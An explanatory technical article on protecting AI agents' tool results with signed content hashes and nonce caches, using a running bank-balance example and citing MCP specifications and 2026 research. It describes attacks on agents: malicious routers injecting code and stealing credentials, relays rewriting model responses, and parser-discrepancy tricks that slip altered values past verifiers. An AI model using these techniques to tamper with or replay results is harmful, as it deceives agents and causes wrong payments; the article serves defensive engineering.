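# Content hashes and nonce caches for signed tool outputs: detecting tampering and replay

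## What is a signed tool result, and who could change or repeat it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, which are functions outside the model that search a database, run a command, read a web page or query a bank account. The data a tool returns is called the tool result, or tool output. A signed tool result also carries a cryptographic tag that lets a program on the receiving side check who produced the data and whether anyone has altered it since.

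Agents act on what their tools report, often without asking a person first, so a false report can cause a wrong payment or file edit. Someone between the tool and the agent can cause such errors by tampering, which means changing a result on its way, or by replay, which means delivering a genuine old result again. A content hash, a short fingerprint of the data, exposes tampering when a signature protects the hash. A nonce cache, which stores the identifiers of messages the receiver has already accepted, exposes an exact repeat.

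### The path of a tool call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a widely used open standard for connecting models to tools. In the specification's chapter on tool calls, *Tools* (2026), the agent's runtime (the "client") first requests a list of tools from a tool server, which returns each tool's name, description and input schema. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments, and the runtime sends them to the server in a `tools/call` request, which is structured text with an identifying number. The server runs the tool and returns the result in a response with the same number, as text, structured data or both. The runtime then copies the result into the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next output.

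The model never contacts the tool and instead reads what the runtime passes to it. A program outside the model, called the verifier, must check the signature before the agent may use the result. The signer, which holds the key and authenticates the result, may be the tool server, a gateway in front of that server, or the agent's own runtime.

A tool result usually crosses a network twice, first from the tool to the agent's runtime and then from the runtime to the model. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the agent as a loop that calls the model, executes the tool calls it gets back and feeds the results in again. Many agents reach the model through an intermediary called a router, and according to the paper, every tool input and output exists in plain text inside that router while it handles a request. A signature that the runtime checks covers only the first trip, so a router on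 the second can still change what the model reads.

### A bank balance at ten o'clock

One example will serve throughout. At 10:00:00 an agent that pays invoices asks a bank's tool for the balance of account 17, and the tool returns:

`{"account":"17","available":1200,"currency":"EUR"}`

The tool adds the time and a random identifier, shortened here to `k7Q2`, and signs the whole.

An attacker could change an account balance from 1200 to 9200 euros. If the agent uses the altered balance, it may approve a 5000-euro invoice that the account cannot cover.

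Another attacker keeps a copy of the 10:00 result and waits until the money has left the account. When the agent asks for the balance again at 10:04, he holds back the bank's new answer and delivers the old one. The signature is still valid because he hasn't changed any of the bytes the bank signed.

### The cryptographic terms

A cryptographic hash function takes data of any length and returns a fixed-length digest (256 bits for SHA-256). In practice, any change to the data changes the digest, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same digest. But the function needs no key, so an attacker who replaces the balance can compute a matching digest as easily as the bank can.

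A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key that the signer and verifier share. The signer computes a tag from the key and the data, and the verifier recomputes the tag and compares the two. The usual kind, HMAC, is built on a hash function. Anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so a third party cannot tell from the MAC whether the signer or the verifier wrote the message.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, a private one to make the tag and a public one to check it. The bank can give its public key to every agent without letting any of them sign in its name. "Signing" here also covers MACs where the difference does not matter.

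A nonce is a value meant for a single use. The signer includes it in the signed part of a message to identify that message. A verifier that stores the nonces it has accepted can then detect a second delivery.

A timestamp records when the signer made the message, according to the signer's clock. The verifier compares it with its own clock and rejects messages that are too old. The signature must cover both the timestamp and the nonce, since an attacker could otherwise replace them.

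The last two are needed because a signature alone does not prevent replay. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a protocol for signed messages between agents, makes the usual assumption that the Ed25519 signature scheme is unforgeable under chosen-message attack, meaning that even an attacker who has obtained signatures on any messages they choose cannot produce a valid signature on a new message. The attacker can still resend an old message with its original signature.

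This gives three separate properties. A result has integrity if its bytes are the ones the signer signed. Its origin is established if the verifier knows whose key signed it. It is fresh if it is recent and the verifier has not accepted it before. The 9200 result lacks integrity. The 10:00 result delivered at 10:04 has integrity and an established origin, but it is not fresh. Even a fresh result may be out of date, because the balance can change a second after the bank signs it. Ghosh lists proof that a state is current among the things PCM does not attempt.

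### What TLS protects

TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, encrypts the connection between two programs and lets the client confirm which server it has reached. It also detects altered or repeated data within that connection. If a single TLS connection ran directly from the agent to the bank's tool, a stranger on the network could not carry out either attack.

Encryption protects a message only until the end of each connection, and many messages to and from an agent pass over several connections. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses Bring Your Own Key, in which users point an agent at a relay of their choice, for lower prices or to get around regional restrictions. The agent has one encrypted connection to the relay, and the relay has another to the model provider. The relay holds each message in plain text because it has to read the message to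 forward it. An ordinary man-in-the-middle attacker must break a cipher, forge a certificate or hijack a route to get this access, but the relay already has it because the user chose to send messages through it.

Luo and colleagues represent a model's response as a pair *r* = (*x*, *c*), where *x* is the prose that a developer reads and *c* is the part that the agent executes. The agent computes exec(*c*) without first evaluating auth(*c*), which checks whether the model produced *c*, so any *c′* with a valid format runs just as *c* would. The same reasoning applies to tool results. If the runtime accepts any well-formed balance, a relay between the bank and the runtime can supply one.

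The number of agents exposed in this way is less clear than the paper's headline figure suggests. The abstract puts the share of mainstream agents using the configuration at roughly 88%. The survey began with the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large routing service, and found 25 to which a custom endpoint could apply. Of those, 23 (92%) accept a custom endpoint or the user's own credentials. That is a count of programs that permit a relay, and is weak evidence of how many people have set one up.

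The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is also designed to work with intermediaries. Its chapter on remote connections, *Streamable HTTP* (2026), requires clients to copy the method and the tool name into message headers so that load balancers, gateways and monitoring tools can route requests without parsing the body. A server that processes the body must reject a request whose headers disagree with it. This check catches an intermediary that changes the method or tool name in only one place, but not one that makes the same change in both.

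Results are also stored in queues, logs, and saved transcripts that an agent loads when it resumes a task, and TLS does not protect data at rest.

The alternative to this hop-by-hop protection is end-to-end protection, in which the tool makes a tag that travels with the result through every relay and database until the verifier checks it. Encrypting the whole message from end to end would also provide this protection, but Luo and colleagues point out that the relay could then no longer read the fields it needs for routing. A signature makes changes detectable while leaving the text readable. Luo and colleagues compare signing with DKIM, which mail domains use to sign outgoing messages so that recipients need not trust the mail relays in between.

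### The study of 428 routers

In April 2026 Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, published a measurement of what such intermediaries actually do. They bought access to 28 paid routers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted storefronts and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code, which makes nine of 428, or about 2%. Two deployed triggers that adapt the attack to evade detection. Seventeen touched Amazon Web Services credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency using a private key that belonged to them. (*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* puts the number of routers abusing credentials at 18; *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) has apparently added the emptied wallet to the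 17.)

A router can be unsafe even when its operator is honest. In two further experiments, Liu and colleagues leaked an OpenAI key and set up weakly configured decoys to test whether seemingly benign routers would send traffic through them. The leaked key was used to generate 100 million tokens. The decoys drew 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. The researchers also counted 401 sessions already running in a mode where the agent acts without asking for approval.

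The 2% figure applies only to the routers tested. Routers from resale markets and free community lists are probably worse than a company's own gateway, and a router that attacks only under certain conditions may not have attacked during the test. The study also covered only traffic between agent and model, with the injected code arriving in responses presented as the model's. It shows that some people in a relay position do tamper, but it didn't measure how often tool results are altered or replayed.

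*What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a later test, examined 1,686 responses that came through relays on coding and setup tasks and identified no malicious ones. A detector flagged 48 of these responses, along with 16 from official services, but two of the researchers judged all 64 benign. If the 1,686 responses are treated as independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true rate of malicious responses is 0.18%, the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)¹⁶⁸⁶ = 0.05.

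The two findings can both be right because Liu and colleagues counted routers and the later study counted responses. A router that injects code once in several thousand replies would appear in the first count but very likely not in the second. The later test also left out executed tools, secrets and long histories, the conditions a selective attacker would wait for. I would put more weight on the nine positive cases because they establish that the attack happens, though neither study can show how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

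### What MCP and A2A provide in late 2026

The current MCP specification is dated 28 July 2026, and the maintainers plan to release the next version on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). The specification's chapter on tools gives a result a type, content, optional structured data and an error flag, but no signature, hash or nonce. The ID that matches a response to its request can't replace these protections, because a relay can read the ID and copy it onto any response.

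Some existing rules cover tool results, but they would not detect a changed bank balance. Clients should validate results before passing them to the model, and a tool may publish a schema for its output, but 9200 and 1200 are both valid numbers. Servers should also include their name and version in each result. Model Context Protocol's documentation for the official Python kit describes this value as "self-reported and unverified" and suitable only for display, logging and debugging. The July release tightened authorization, the rules by which a client obtains access to a server, but the announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) does not mention message signing among the changes.

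The same specification does call for cryptographic protection in a related case, where a server needs more input in the middle of a call and gives the client a block of saved state to return with its next request. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) instructs servers to treat the returned state as attacker-controlled. If the state affects authorization, access to resources or business logic, servers must protect it with an HMAC or authenticated encryption and reject it if the check fails. To guard against replay, they should include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request in the state. These measures do not guarantee single use, so under the specification a server that needs single use must enforce it itself. These rules protect the server against the client. The chapter on tools has no equivalent rules to protect an agent that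 relies on the server's answer.

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) examined the December 2024 MCP specification and found no message authentication, integrity check or replay protection beyond what the transport supplied. In May 2026, the US National Security Agency published guidance outlining gaps that people must close before they use MCP in security-critical environments. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes closing them by wrapping existing MCP messages in signed envelopes with replay protection. It is an Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not a standard, and its August 2026 revision expires in February 2027.

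Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google started, covers messages between agents. According to Ghosh, version 1.0 lets an agent's owner sign its Agent Card, which describes the agent to others. The signature helps a receiver establish who the agent is, but it doesn't cover data the agent later passes on, such as a balance. Ghosh finds no way in either A2A or MCP for a receiver to independently check a sender's claims about what it did.

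A developer who wants signed tool results in late 2026 therefore has to add them on top of both protocols.

### Where an attacker can stand

An attacker's position in the system determines what he can do to the balance. The table covers the case where the bank's tool signs its results and the agent's verifier checks the signature.

| Position | What the attacker holds | Changing 1200 to 9200 | Delivering the 10:00 result at 10:04 |
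|---|---|---|---|
| Relay or gateway | Each message, while forwarding it | The signature no longer matches | The signature still matches |
| Storage: queue, log, transcript | Old results together with their signatures | The signature no longer matches | The signature still matches, even months later |
| Another agent | Results that it received legitimately | The signature no longer matches, unless the agent passes on only a paraphrase | The signature still matches, and the new receiver may never have seen the message |
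| The tool itself | The signing key | The tool can sign 9200 from the start | The tool can sign the old balance with a new time and nonce |

A relay's software, as well as its operator, could change or repeat a signed tool result. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used routing package, in March 2026. These versions collected credentials and wallets from the machines that installed them. A company that ran its own gateway to avoid dubious resellers could still have installed one.

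Another agent is a difficult case because it may be entitled to the message. Ghosh assumes an adversary who fully controls the sending agent, keeps every message it has ever received, and can replay, reorder, drop or redirect messages. Such an agent can forward the bank's signed result to an agent that never requested it. It can also write "account 17 has 9200 euros available" in its own words. The bank's signature does not cover that sentence, and the agent's own signature would prove only that the agent wrote it.

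An attacker who controls the tool, unlike one in the other positions, can sign results because the tool makes the signature. Maloyan and Namiot consider an attacker who controls one of several MCP servers connected to the same agent. Results from all the servers enter one context, so text from the compromised server can influence which calls the model makes to the others. If that server signs its results, the verifier will find every signature valid.

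## How does a content hash show that a result was changed?

The signer hashes the result and signs the digest. The verifier hashes the result it received and compares that digest with the signed one. If the two differ, the received result is not the one the signer hashed, and the verifier rejects it.

### The check, step by step

In the running example, a bank's tool reports a balance of 1200 euros and an attacker changes the figure to 9200. H is the hash function, here SHA-256, and κ (kappa) is the canonical form, a function that turns data into one agreed byte sequence. D₁₂₀₀ and D₉₂₀₀ are the digests of the genuine and altered results. The tool signs a short header that contains the digest, so it doesn't have to sign the result itself.

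1. The tool puts the result into canonical form and hashes it: H(κ(result)) = D₁₂₀₀.
2. It writes a header containing D₁₂₀₀, the time 10:00:00 and the nonce `k7Q2`.
3. It signs the header with its private key and sends the result, the header and the signature.
4. The attacker changes `1200` to `9200` in the result and forwards the rest untouched.
5. The verifier checks the signature on the header with the bank's public key. This check succeeds, because the attacker left the header alone.
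6. The verifier puts the received result into canonical form, hashes it and gets D₉₂₀₀.
7. It compares D₉₂₀₀ with the D₁₂₀₀ in the header. They differ, so it rejects the result, and the model never reads it.

The verifier can tell from the mismatch that the content changed, but not which part, because changing one digit in the content gives a digest with no visible relation to the old one. The verifier should discard the result and call the tool again.

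A verifier that stops after step 5 accepts the 9200 because the signature is valid, even though the signed header describes a different result. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) illustrates this case for a proposed scheme in which language model providers sign their API responses. If an attacker alters a response in transit, the signature may still verify, but the recomputed digest exposes the change. AEX accepts a response only if the signature is valid, the verifier trusts the signer, and the recomputed digests match the signed ones. The digest check is easy to forget because the usual library function for checking a signature takes only the signed bytes, the signature and a key, so it can return "true" even if the result was changed. A safer function would also take the result and return it only if both the signature and digest checks pass.

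Some designs put the signature inside the JSON object it protects. The signature does not exist yet when the signer computes the hash, so both the signer and the verifier have to leave that field out. An AEX verifier removes only the top-level field `attestation` and hashes the rest, including any nested field with the same name. AEX also puts a fixed label in front of the data before hashing it, such as AEX-RESP-V1 for a complete response. Ghosh's PCM, which uses one key to sign both messages and permissions, also gives each its own label before signing, so an attacker cannot present a signed permission as a signed message.

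### Why the hash needs a signature

Since a hash needs no key, an attacker can also overwrite an unsigned D₁₂₀₀ with D₉₂₀₀, and the verifier's comparison then succeeds.

Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, tested this attack on stored machine-learning models. Modelstamp is a Python library that saves a model with a manifest, a second file that holds the model file's SHA-256 digest. The user can also protect the manifest with an HMAC. Dhekne ran eight scenarios, using simple Python objects in place of real models, and all eight matched the outcomes Dhekne had written down in advance.

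| What the attacker does | Verifier's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the model file only | Rejects | The digests differ |
| Replaces the file and its unsigned manifest | Accepts | The new digest matches the new file |
| Edits the digest in an unsigned manifest | Rejects | The digests differ |
| Edits the model's description in an unsigned manifest | Accepts | The digest covers only the file |
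| Replaces a signed pair with an unsigned pair | Rejects | The verifier requires an HMAC |
| Signs a replacement pair with an untrusted key | Rejects | The HMAC is wrong |
| Signs a replacement pair with the shared key | Accepts | Anyone with the key can make a valid HMAC |
| Puts back an older signed pair | Accepts | The old HMAC is still valid |

The first two rows differ only in whether the attacker also replaced the manifest. The HMAC lets the verifier detect that replacement because it covers the manifest, which contains the digest. To change the file undetected, an attacker now needs a valid tag for the new manifest. But the verifier must reject any manifest without a tag, or the attacker can leave the tag out.

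These scenarios are constructed cases with predictable answers, and Dhekne warns against reading eight out of eight as a detection rate. They do show the logic, which also applies to tool results, with the balance in place of the model file and the header in place of the manifest. The fourth row applies here too. If the bank's header named the account but the signature covered only the digest of the amount, an attacker could relabel the balance of account 17 as that of account 71. Putting back an older signed pair is a replay, which a content hash cannot detect.

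### What would an attacker have to break?

To substitute other content after the bank has signed D₁₂₀₀, a relay needs content with the same digest. A hash function has *second-preimage resistance* if, given an input *x*, nobody can feasibly find a different input *x′* with H(*x′*) = H(*x*). The relay has to defeat this property because the bank chose *x* and the relay can choose only *x′*. Trying inputs one by one would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts for an ideal hash of SHA-256's length. The input would also have to be a well-formed result with a balance that suited the relay's operator.

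An attacker who can influence what the signer signs has an easier task, because he can choose both inputs and needs only two that have the same digest. A hash function that makes finding such a pair infeasible has *collision resistance*. For an ideal 256-bit hash, finding one takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, because *N* digests form roughly *N*²/2 pairs and any pair may match.

Suppose that a tool fetches web pages and signs them. Someone could write a harmless version of a page and a harmful one with the same digest, wait for the tool to sign the harmless version, and have a relay deliver the harmful one with the same signature. A dishonest tool could also show one version to an auditor and the other to the agent. Researchers have published collisions for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so neither should be used for content hashes. Nobody has published a collision for the full SHA-256. Both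 Ghosh and Luo et al. assume collision resistance in their security arguments. This assumption also covers a relay that looks for a different result matching an already signed digest, because such a second preimage forms a collision with the original result.

### Why sign a digest instead of the whole result?

Signing a digest does not make the signature stronger. ECDSA, the scheme Sharif chose for MCPS, already hashes its input before signing. With standard Ed25519, signing a digest is slightly weaker than signing the full body, because only the full-body signature stays secure if someone finds a collision in the hash function.

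A SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes whatever the size of the result, so the signed header stays small and can be sent or stored separately from the content. Luo and colleagues suggest that model providers put a signature over the digest in a single response header, which existing clients could ignore. If the signing key is kept in a separate security device, that device only has to receive the header. An auditor can keep signed headers for years while the operator deletes the private data they cover, and anyone who still has a copy of the data can later show that it matches.

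Hashing takes little time at the sizes agents usually handle. Dhekne measured a median of 0.032 seconds to verify a 10 MiB file and 3.334 seconds for 1 GiB, or roughly 307 to 312 MiB per second. Each median comes from only three runs on one machine, with the file already in the memory cache. At that rate, a 10-kilobyte result would take about 0.03 milliseconds to hash, plus some fixed overhead.

### When a hash reveals the content

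A published or logged hash hides the data only if the data is hard to guess. Suppose an observer finds D₁₂₀₀ in a log and knows that it belongs to a balance of account 17 in whole euros. He can write out the result for every balance from 0 to 999,999, hash each one and look for D₁₂₀₀. Each candidate fits into one 64-byte block of SHA-256, so at Dhekne's hashing rate the million candidates would take about a fifth of a second, excluding the overhead of each call. A slower hash function would add little protection, because there are so few balances to try.

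AEX's signed attestations contain a hash of the client's request. Guan points out that without a nonce, the same request always gives the same hash, so an observer can recognise repeats. The observer can also recover "low-entropy" requests (those with few plausible values) by hashing likely values and comparing the results. AEX lets the client add a random nonce to the hashed data, and Guan strongly encourages this wherever privacy matters.

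That remedy is incomplete if the nonce is stored next to the hash. In AEX the issuer returns the nonce to the client, and someone who reads both in a log can include the nonce in each guess. The nonce still prevents them from linking repeated requests by their hashes or using a table computed in advance, but it doesn't increase the number of guesses they need to try. The formula for the hash of a complete, unstreamed response contains no nonce, and Guan notes that low-entropy outputs may be guessable too.

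PCM uses a secret value instead. Its signer records the arguments of each tool call without showing them in the log, as a commitment:

commitment = HMAC*ₛ*(H({tool, arguments}))

Here *s* is a fresh random 32-byte value, called a salt, which serves as the HMAC key. The signer gives the salt only to the agent that made the call, so an observer without it cannot test guesses about the arguments. To prove what the arguments were, the agent discloses them along with the salt. The receiver then recomputes the commitment and compares it with the original in constant time, so that the duration of the comparison reveals nothing. The agent cannot substitute different arguments, because it would need to find another salt and set of arguments that produce the same HMAC.

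In the bank example, the log would hold a salted commitment to the balance, and whoever is allowed to check the balance would get the salt. They could still pass the salt on, so Ghosh advises agents to disclose only the records needed to support a claim.

### Which bytes should the hash cover?

The verifier hashes the canonical form κ(result), so it accepts an altered result *r′* in place of *r* whenever κ(*r′*) = κ(*r*), even if no one can find a collision in SHA-256. Canonicalization must therefore remove all harmless formatting differences and preserve every difference that could affect what the agent does.

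JSON, the text format of most tool results, allows many spellings of the same data. A relay might turn the bank's result into this:

`{ "currency": "EUR", "available": 1200.0, "account": "17" }`

The order of the fields, the spacing and the decimal point have changed, but the balance has not. Relays and gateways make such changes unintentionally when they parse the text and write it out again. Sharif gives the example of an object containing the number 1.0, which Node.js writes as `{"a":1}` and Python as `{"a": 1.0}`. A hash of the raw text would differ each time, even though the data is the same.

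Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define a common form that avoids this. JCS, also known as RFC 8785, removes the spaces between elements, sorts the fields of each object by the numeric codes of their characters, writes numbers as JavaScript does and escapes as few characters as possible. Both versions of the balance then become the same 50 bytes:

`{"account":"17","available":1200,"currency":"EUR"}`

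Rundgren and colleagues explain that the data can still travel in its original form, because the signer and the verifier each compute the canonical form themselves. PCM, AEX and MCPS all use JCS, although its specification is an informational RFC from the independent stream, not an internet standard. Modelstamp's HMAC uses a simpler form with sorted keys and compact separators. That is enough while the same library makes and checks the tag, but the 1.0 example shows what could go wrong if another program had to check it.

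#### Where parsers disagree

JCS starts from data that a program has already parsed, and two programs may parse the same text differently. Duplicate field names offer an attacker the clearest opening:

`{"account":"17","available":1200,"available":9200,"currency":"EUR"}`

Suppose the verifier's parser keeps the first value of `available` and the agent's runtime keeps the last. The verifier computes D₁₂₀₀, finds it in the signed header and accepts the result. The runtime parses the original text again and reads 9200. According to *JSON Canonicalization*, the documentation for a Go implementation of JCS, the scheme restricts its input to I-JSON, a stricter subset of JSON that forbids duplicate names. This restriction helps only if the parser enforces it. PCM requires its verifiers to reject any text with duplicate names before they check anything else.

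Large numbers can cause the same failure. JCS treats numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which represent every whole number exactly up to 2⁵³ but skip some above it. A floating-point parser reads 9007199254740993 (2⁵³ + 1) as 9007199254740992, whereas Python keeps all the digits of a whole number. An attacker could therefore change the last digit of a long reference number without changing the digest that a floating-point verifier computes, and a payment program in Python would use the altered number. PCM rejects whole numbers beyond ±(2⁵³ − 1). A signer can also send long numbers as strings, as the bank does with the account number.

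The number `1e400`, a 1 followed by 400 zeros, exceeds the largest floating-point value, which is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Ghosh found that one JSON parser read it as infinity and another reported an error. This difference caused all 5 disagreements between two separately written verifiers on the 879 messages in the first full run of the PCM benchmark. An agent that read the balance as infinite would find it sufficient for any invoice. PCM now rejects the whole text as bad input. A verifier that cannot compute a canonical form must reject the result, because if it skipped the hash check instead, an attacker could disable the check by including one such number.

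Comparing parsed values is also unreliable. Python treats `true` and `1` as equal, so a program that compares parsed objects may match `{"amount": true}` with `{"amount": 1}`, even though their canonical bytes differ. In one PCM check, this could have let a person's approval of one set of arguments count for another, so PCM compares the JCS bytes.

Base64, which represents binary data as text, can have several spellings for the same bytes. Each character stands for six bits, and when the data doesn't fill the last character, some bits are unused. The single byte for the letter M is normally `TQ==`, but a lenient decoder also accepts `TR==` and 14 other spellings. A 64-byte Ed25519 signature also leaves four bits unused, so it has 16 spellings. Anyone can switch between them without the key. This changes the hash of any text that includes the signature, though it doesn't let an attacker change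 what the signer signed. PCM links each permission to its parent by hashing the signed parent, so a respelled signature would break the link. It therefore accepts only canonical base64, which stays exactly the same when decoded and encoded again. PCM and MCPS still differ on the canonical spelling, since PCM requires the padding characters at the end and MCPS omits them.

#### The strict-reading rule

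Ghosh responds to all these cases with one rule. Let ρ₁, …, ρₖ be the parsers that real programs apply to a field *x*, and let *G* be a set of simply written inputs on which they are known to agree. PCM reads the field as

- ρ₁(*x*), if *x* is in *G* and ρ₁(*x*) = … = ρₖ(*x*);
- "won't parse", otherwise.

How PCM handles a problem field depends on whether the sender could have written it differently. PCM refuses the whole message if a number is beyond the floating-point range, because the sender could have written another number. But the sender cannot change the record of a web address they really visited, so if two programs read that address differently, PCM treats the sender's claim about it as unproven and may still accept the message.

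Agreement on bytes is not enough, because programs can interpret the same bytes differently. For example, all verifiers would compute the same hash for the address `http://0127.0.0.1/`. But one common function reads the leading zero as marking an octal number and gets 87.0.0.1, while the macOS resolver ignores the zero and contacts 127.0.0.1. In Ghosh's benchmark, a sender on a macOS machine could use this address to make an earlier draft of PCM prove contact with an address the sender had never reached. PCM now accepts numeric addresses only as four plain decimal numbers without leading zeros.

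The rule causes some honest senders to be rejected or lose a proof, and it protects only against parser disagreements that the specification's author knew about. After Ghosh added the rule for numbers, the two verifiers agreed on all 926 messages of the final benchmark. This is good evidence that the specification is precise enough to implement twice, but weaker evidence about parsers in general, because both verifiers come from the same project and may miss the same problems.

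#### Parse once, or hash the raw bytes

Most of these attacks depend on a second parse after the hash check. The verifier can prevent them by giving the runtime the canonical text it hashed, so the model and every later program start from that text. In the duplicate-name example, the runtime would then receive only the 1200.

A verifier can also hash the exact bytes, which avoids canonicalisation. Modelstamp does this for the model file and checks the hash before loading it, because loading some Python model formats can run code hidden in the file. A verifier that uses JCS has to parse first, so its parser handles the attacker's text before any check has passed. This is a good reason for limits such as PCM's maximum of 128 nested levels.

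A relay that rewrites JSON changes the result's raw bytes. The signer can prevent this by putting the whole result in a single text field, which the relay copies as one string. Intermediate programs then have to unpack the string to read its contents, and if the signer encodes it in base64, it becomes a third longer. This is probably the simpler choice when the relay doesn't need to read the result.

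### Signing the whole result or selected fields

Even a canonical hash of the whole result will not match if a gateway adds a tracking number or rewrites a piece of text. Signing only selected fields avoids these false alarms but leaves the other fields open to undetected changes.

In AEX the signer also signs a hash of the client's request, and the client chooses whether that hash covers the whole request, everything except a named list of fields, or only the fields on a named list. With the last choice, AEX records which listed fields were absent so that an intermediary can't add one undetected. Suppose the bank's signature covered `account`, `available`, `currency` and, if present, `overdraft`. If the signed data didn't record that `overdraft` was missing, an attacker could add an overdraft of 10,000 euros to a result that had none.

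Luo and colleagues also sign selected parts in sign-c, their scheme for responses that pass through a relay. The scheme places a signing gateway in front of the model and a checking program, the shim, beside the agent. Its canonical form keeps only what the authors call the execution contract: the ordered tool calls, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the reason why the model stopped. The gateway signs

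*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*))⟩

where *q* is the request, *c* the part of the response that the agent executes, and *s* and *t* identify the session and turn. The shim recomputes all four parts and allows the action only if they match *b* and the signature is valid. A relay may reorder fields or reword the prose without causing a rejection. If it changes an argument of a tool call, H(κ(*c*)) changes and the shim rejects the response.

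| What the signer hashes | Harmless change that causes a rejection | Change that passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bytes | A new space or field order | None |
| Canonical form of everything | An added tracking field | New spaces or field order |
| All fields except a named list | A new field outside the list | Any change to a listed field |
| Only a named list of fields | A different spelling inside a listed field | Any change to an unlisted field |
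| sign-c's execution contract | None in the reformatting the authors tested | Any change to prose or usage data |

This trade-off is reasonable for model responses when the agent executes the tool calls and a person reads the prose. But some agents execute code from the body of a response. CaMeL, a defence against malicious instructions, executes Python code that the model writes, and Luo and colleagues attacked it by inserting an action as the first statement of that code. They acknowledge that κ has to include the code for such agents.

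Tool results are different because the model reads all of their text and may act on any of it. A sentence such as "this account is frozen" can matter as much as the number 1200. The published execution contract lists tool calls and the stopping reason, but not the text of tool results. On the first trip, from the bank to the runtime, sign-c offers no protection because neither of its two programs runs at the bank. The runtime then sends the balance to the model as part of request *q*. The shim signs requests too, but Luo and colleagues define κ the same way in both directions. Under a literal reading of that definition, a relay could change 1200 to 9200 in the request without changing κ(*q*).

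sign-c's optional encryption layer would expose this change, because it uses authenticated encryption for the message body, which detects alterations as well as hiding the text. Without that layer, κ would have to include each tool result together with the identifier of the call that produced it. This omission is awkward given the authors' own list of attacks, which includes overwriting scores and results to influence the agent's decisions.

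It is therefore safer to sign all of a tool result's content except named fields that the runtime removes before the model reads the result. A tracking number is a suitable field to exclude, but the currency is not, because 1200 Japanese yen is worth much less than 1200 euros.

### Truncated, streamed and summarised results

Programs often shorten a signed tool result to save space in the model's context, and the shortened text no longer matches the digest. If the agent's own runtime shortens the result, it can check the full version first. If a relay shortens it, the verifier has to reject the result, because it cannot distinguish harmless shortening from an attack. For example, an attacker could cut off a list of transactions just before the entry that emptied the account.

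A tool that shortens its own output can sign the shortened version. It should then include a field that marks the output as shortened, and the signature should cover that field. Otherwise the agent may mistake a partial output for a complete one.

A tool or model may stream its output in chunks so that the receiver can start work before the output is complete. The digest of the whole output is unavailable until the last chunk arrives. Signing each chunk separately would protect its content, but an attacker could still drop chunks or reorder them.

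AEX links the chunks in a hash chain. It starts the chain from the hash of the request, and for each chunk *Cᵢ* computes

*Hᵢ* = H(label, *i*, κ(*Cᵢ*))
chain*ᵢ* = H(chain*ᵢ*₋₁, *Hᵢ*)

The value after the last chunk, chain*ₙ*, is the digest of the complete output. It depends on the content, position and number of the chunks, so removing or swapping chunks changes the digest. The signer attaches a final signature to the last chunk. It may also sign intermediate values, called checkpoints, which let the client verify the output up to each one.

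An attacker can mislead an agent by cutting the stream after a checkpoint, which leaves a correctly signed first part. For example, the first chunk might contain the balance of 1200 euros and the missing second chunk a notice that the bank has frozen the account. AEX therefore separates a verified beginning from a complete output, and reports truncation if the stream ends without a valid final signature. An agent that makes payments should wait for the complete output, even though it loses the speed of streaming.

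The chain also breaks when an honest gateway merges two chunks into one, since this changes both the chunks and how many there are. Luo and colleagues intend their canonical form to stay the same when a stream is reassembled, but they did not include reassembly in their tests of harmless reformatting.

A summary cannot match the original digest. If a gateway reduces the bank's result to "account 17 cannot cover the invoice", canonicalizing that sentence cannot recover the 50 signed bytes. AEX handles such changes with signed receipts. The bank signs a receipt for the original digest, D₁₂₀₀. The gateway signs another stating that it turned the output with digest D₁₂₀₀ into an output with digest Dₛ, the digest of the summary. A final signature covers Dₛ and both receipts. The verifier doesn't need to see the original result. It hashes the summary it received, compares the digest with Dₛ, and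 checks that the receipts link Dₛ back to D₁₂₀₀ and that every signature is trusted.

The verifier would notice if the relay altered the summary afterwards, but if the gateway wrote a false summary, every digest and signature would still be correct. Guan states that AEX does not prove that a transformation is correct or reasonable. The receipts identify who made the summary and which signed result it supposedly came from. An agent that needs the balance for a payment is better off receiving the bank's signed result with the summary, so that its verifier can check the 1200 directly.

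## How does a nonce cache recognise a repeated message?

The verifier stores the nonce of every message it accepts and rejects any later message from the same signer with the same nonce. It needs this record because the hash and signature checks can't detect a replay. They depend only on the message and the key, so when the attacker delivers the bank's 10:00 result again at 10:04, it passes both checks again.

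A time limit does not always stop a replay. By default, Sharif's MCPS accepts messages up to 300 seconds old, plus 60 seconds to allow for differences between clocks, so the replayed balance, at 240 seconds old, is within the limit. Operators may shorten the 300 seconds to 30, but a program can deliver a second copy within milliseconds.

### The algorithm

The verifier below combines the nonce cache with the earlier checks. The bank's header now also names the signer and the agent the bank made the result for.

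```
admit(message):
  1  parse the header and result; reject if a field is missing or malformed
  2  find the trusted key of the signer; reject if there is none
  3  reject unless the signature on the header is valid under that key
  4  reject unless H(κ(result)) equals the digest in the header
  5  reject unless the time is within the window and the receiver is this agent
  6  insert (signer, nonce) into the cache if absent; reject if it was present
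  7  pass the result to the agent's runtime
```

At 10:00 the cache has no entry for (bank, `k7Q2`), so step 6 adds one and the runtime gets the balance. At 10:04 the replayed message passes steps 1 to 5 and fails at step 6.

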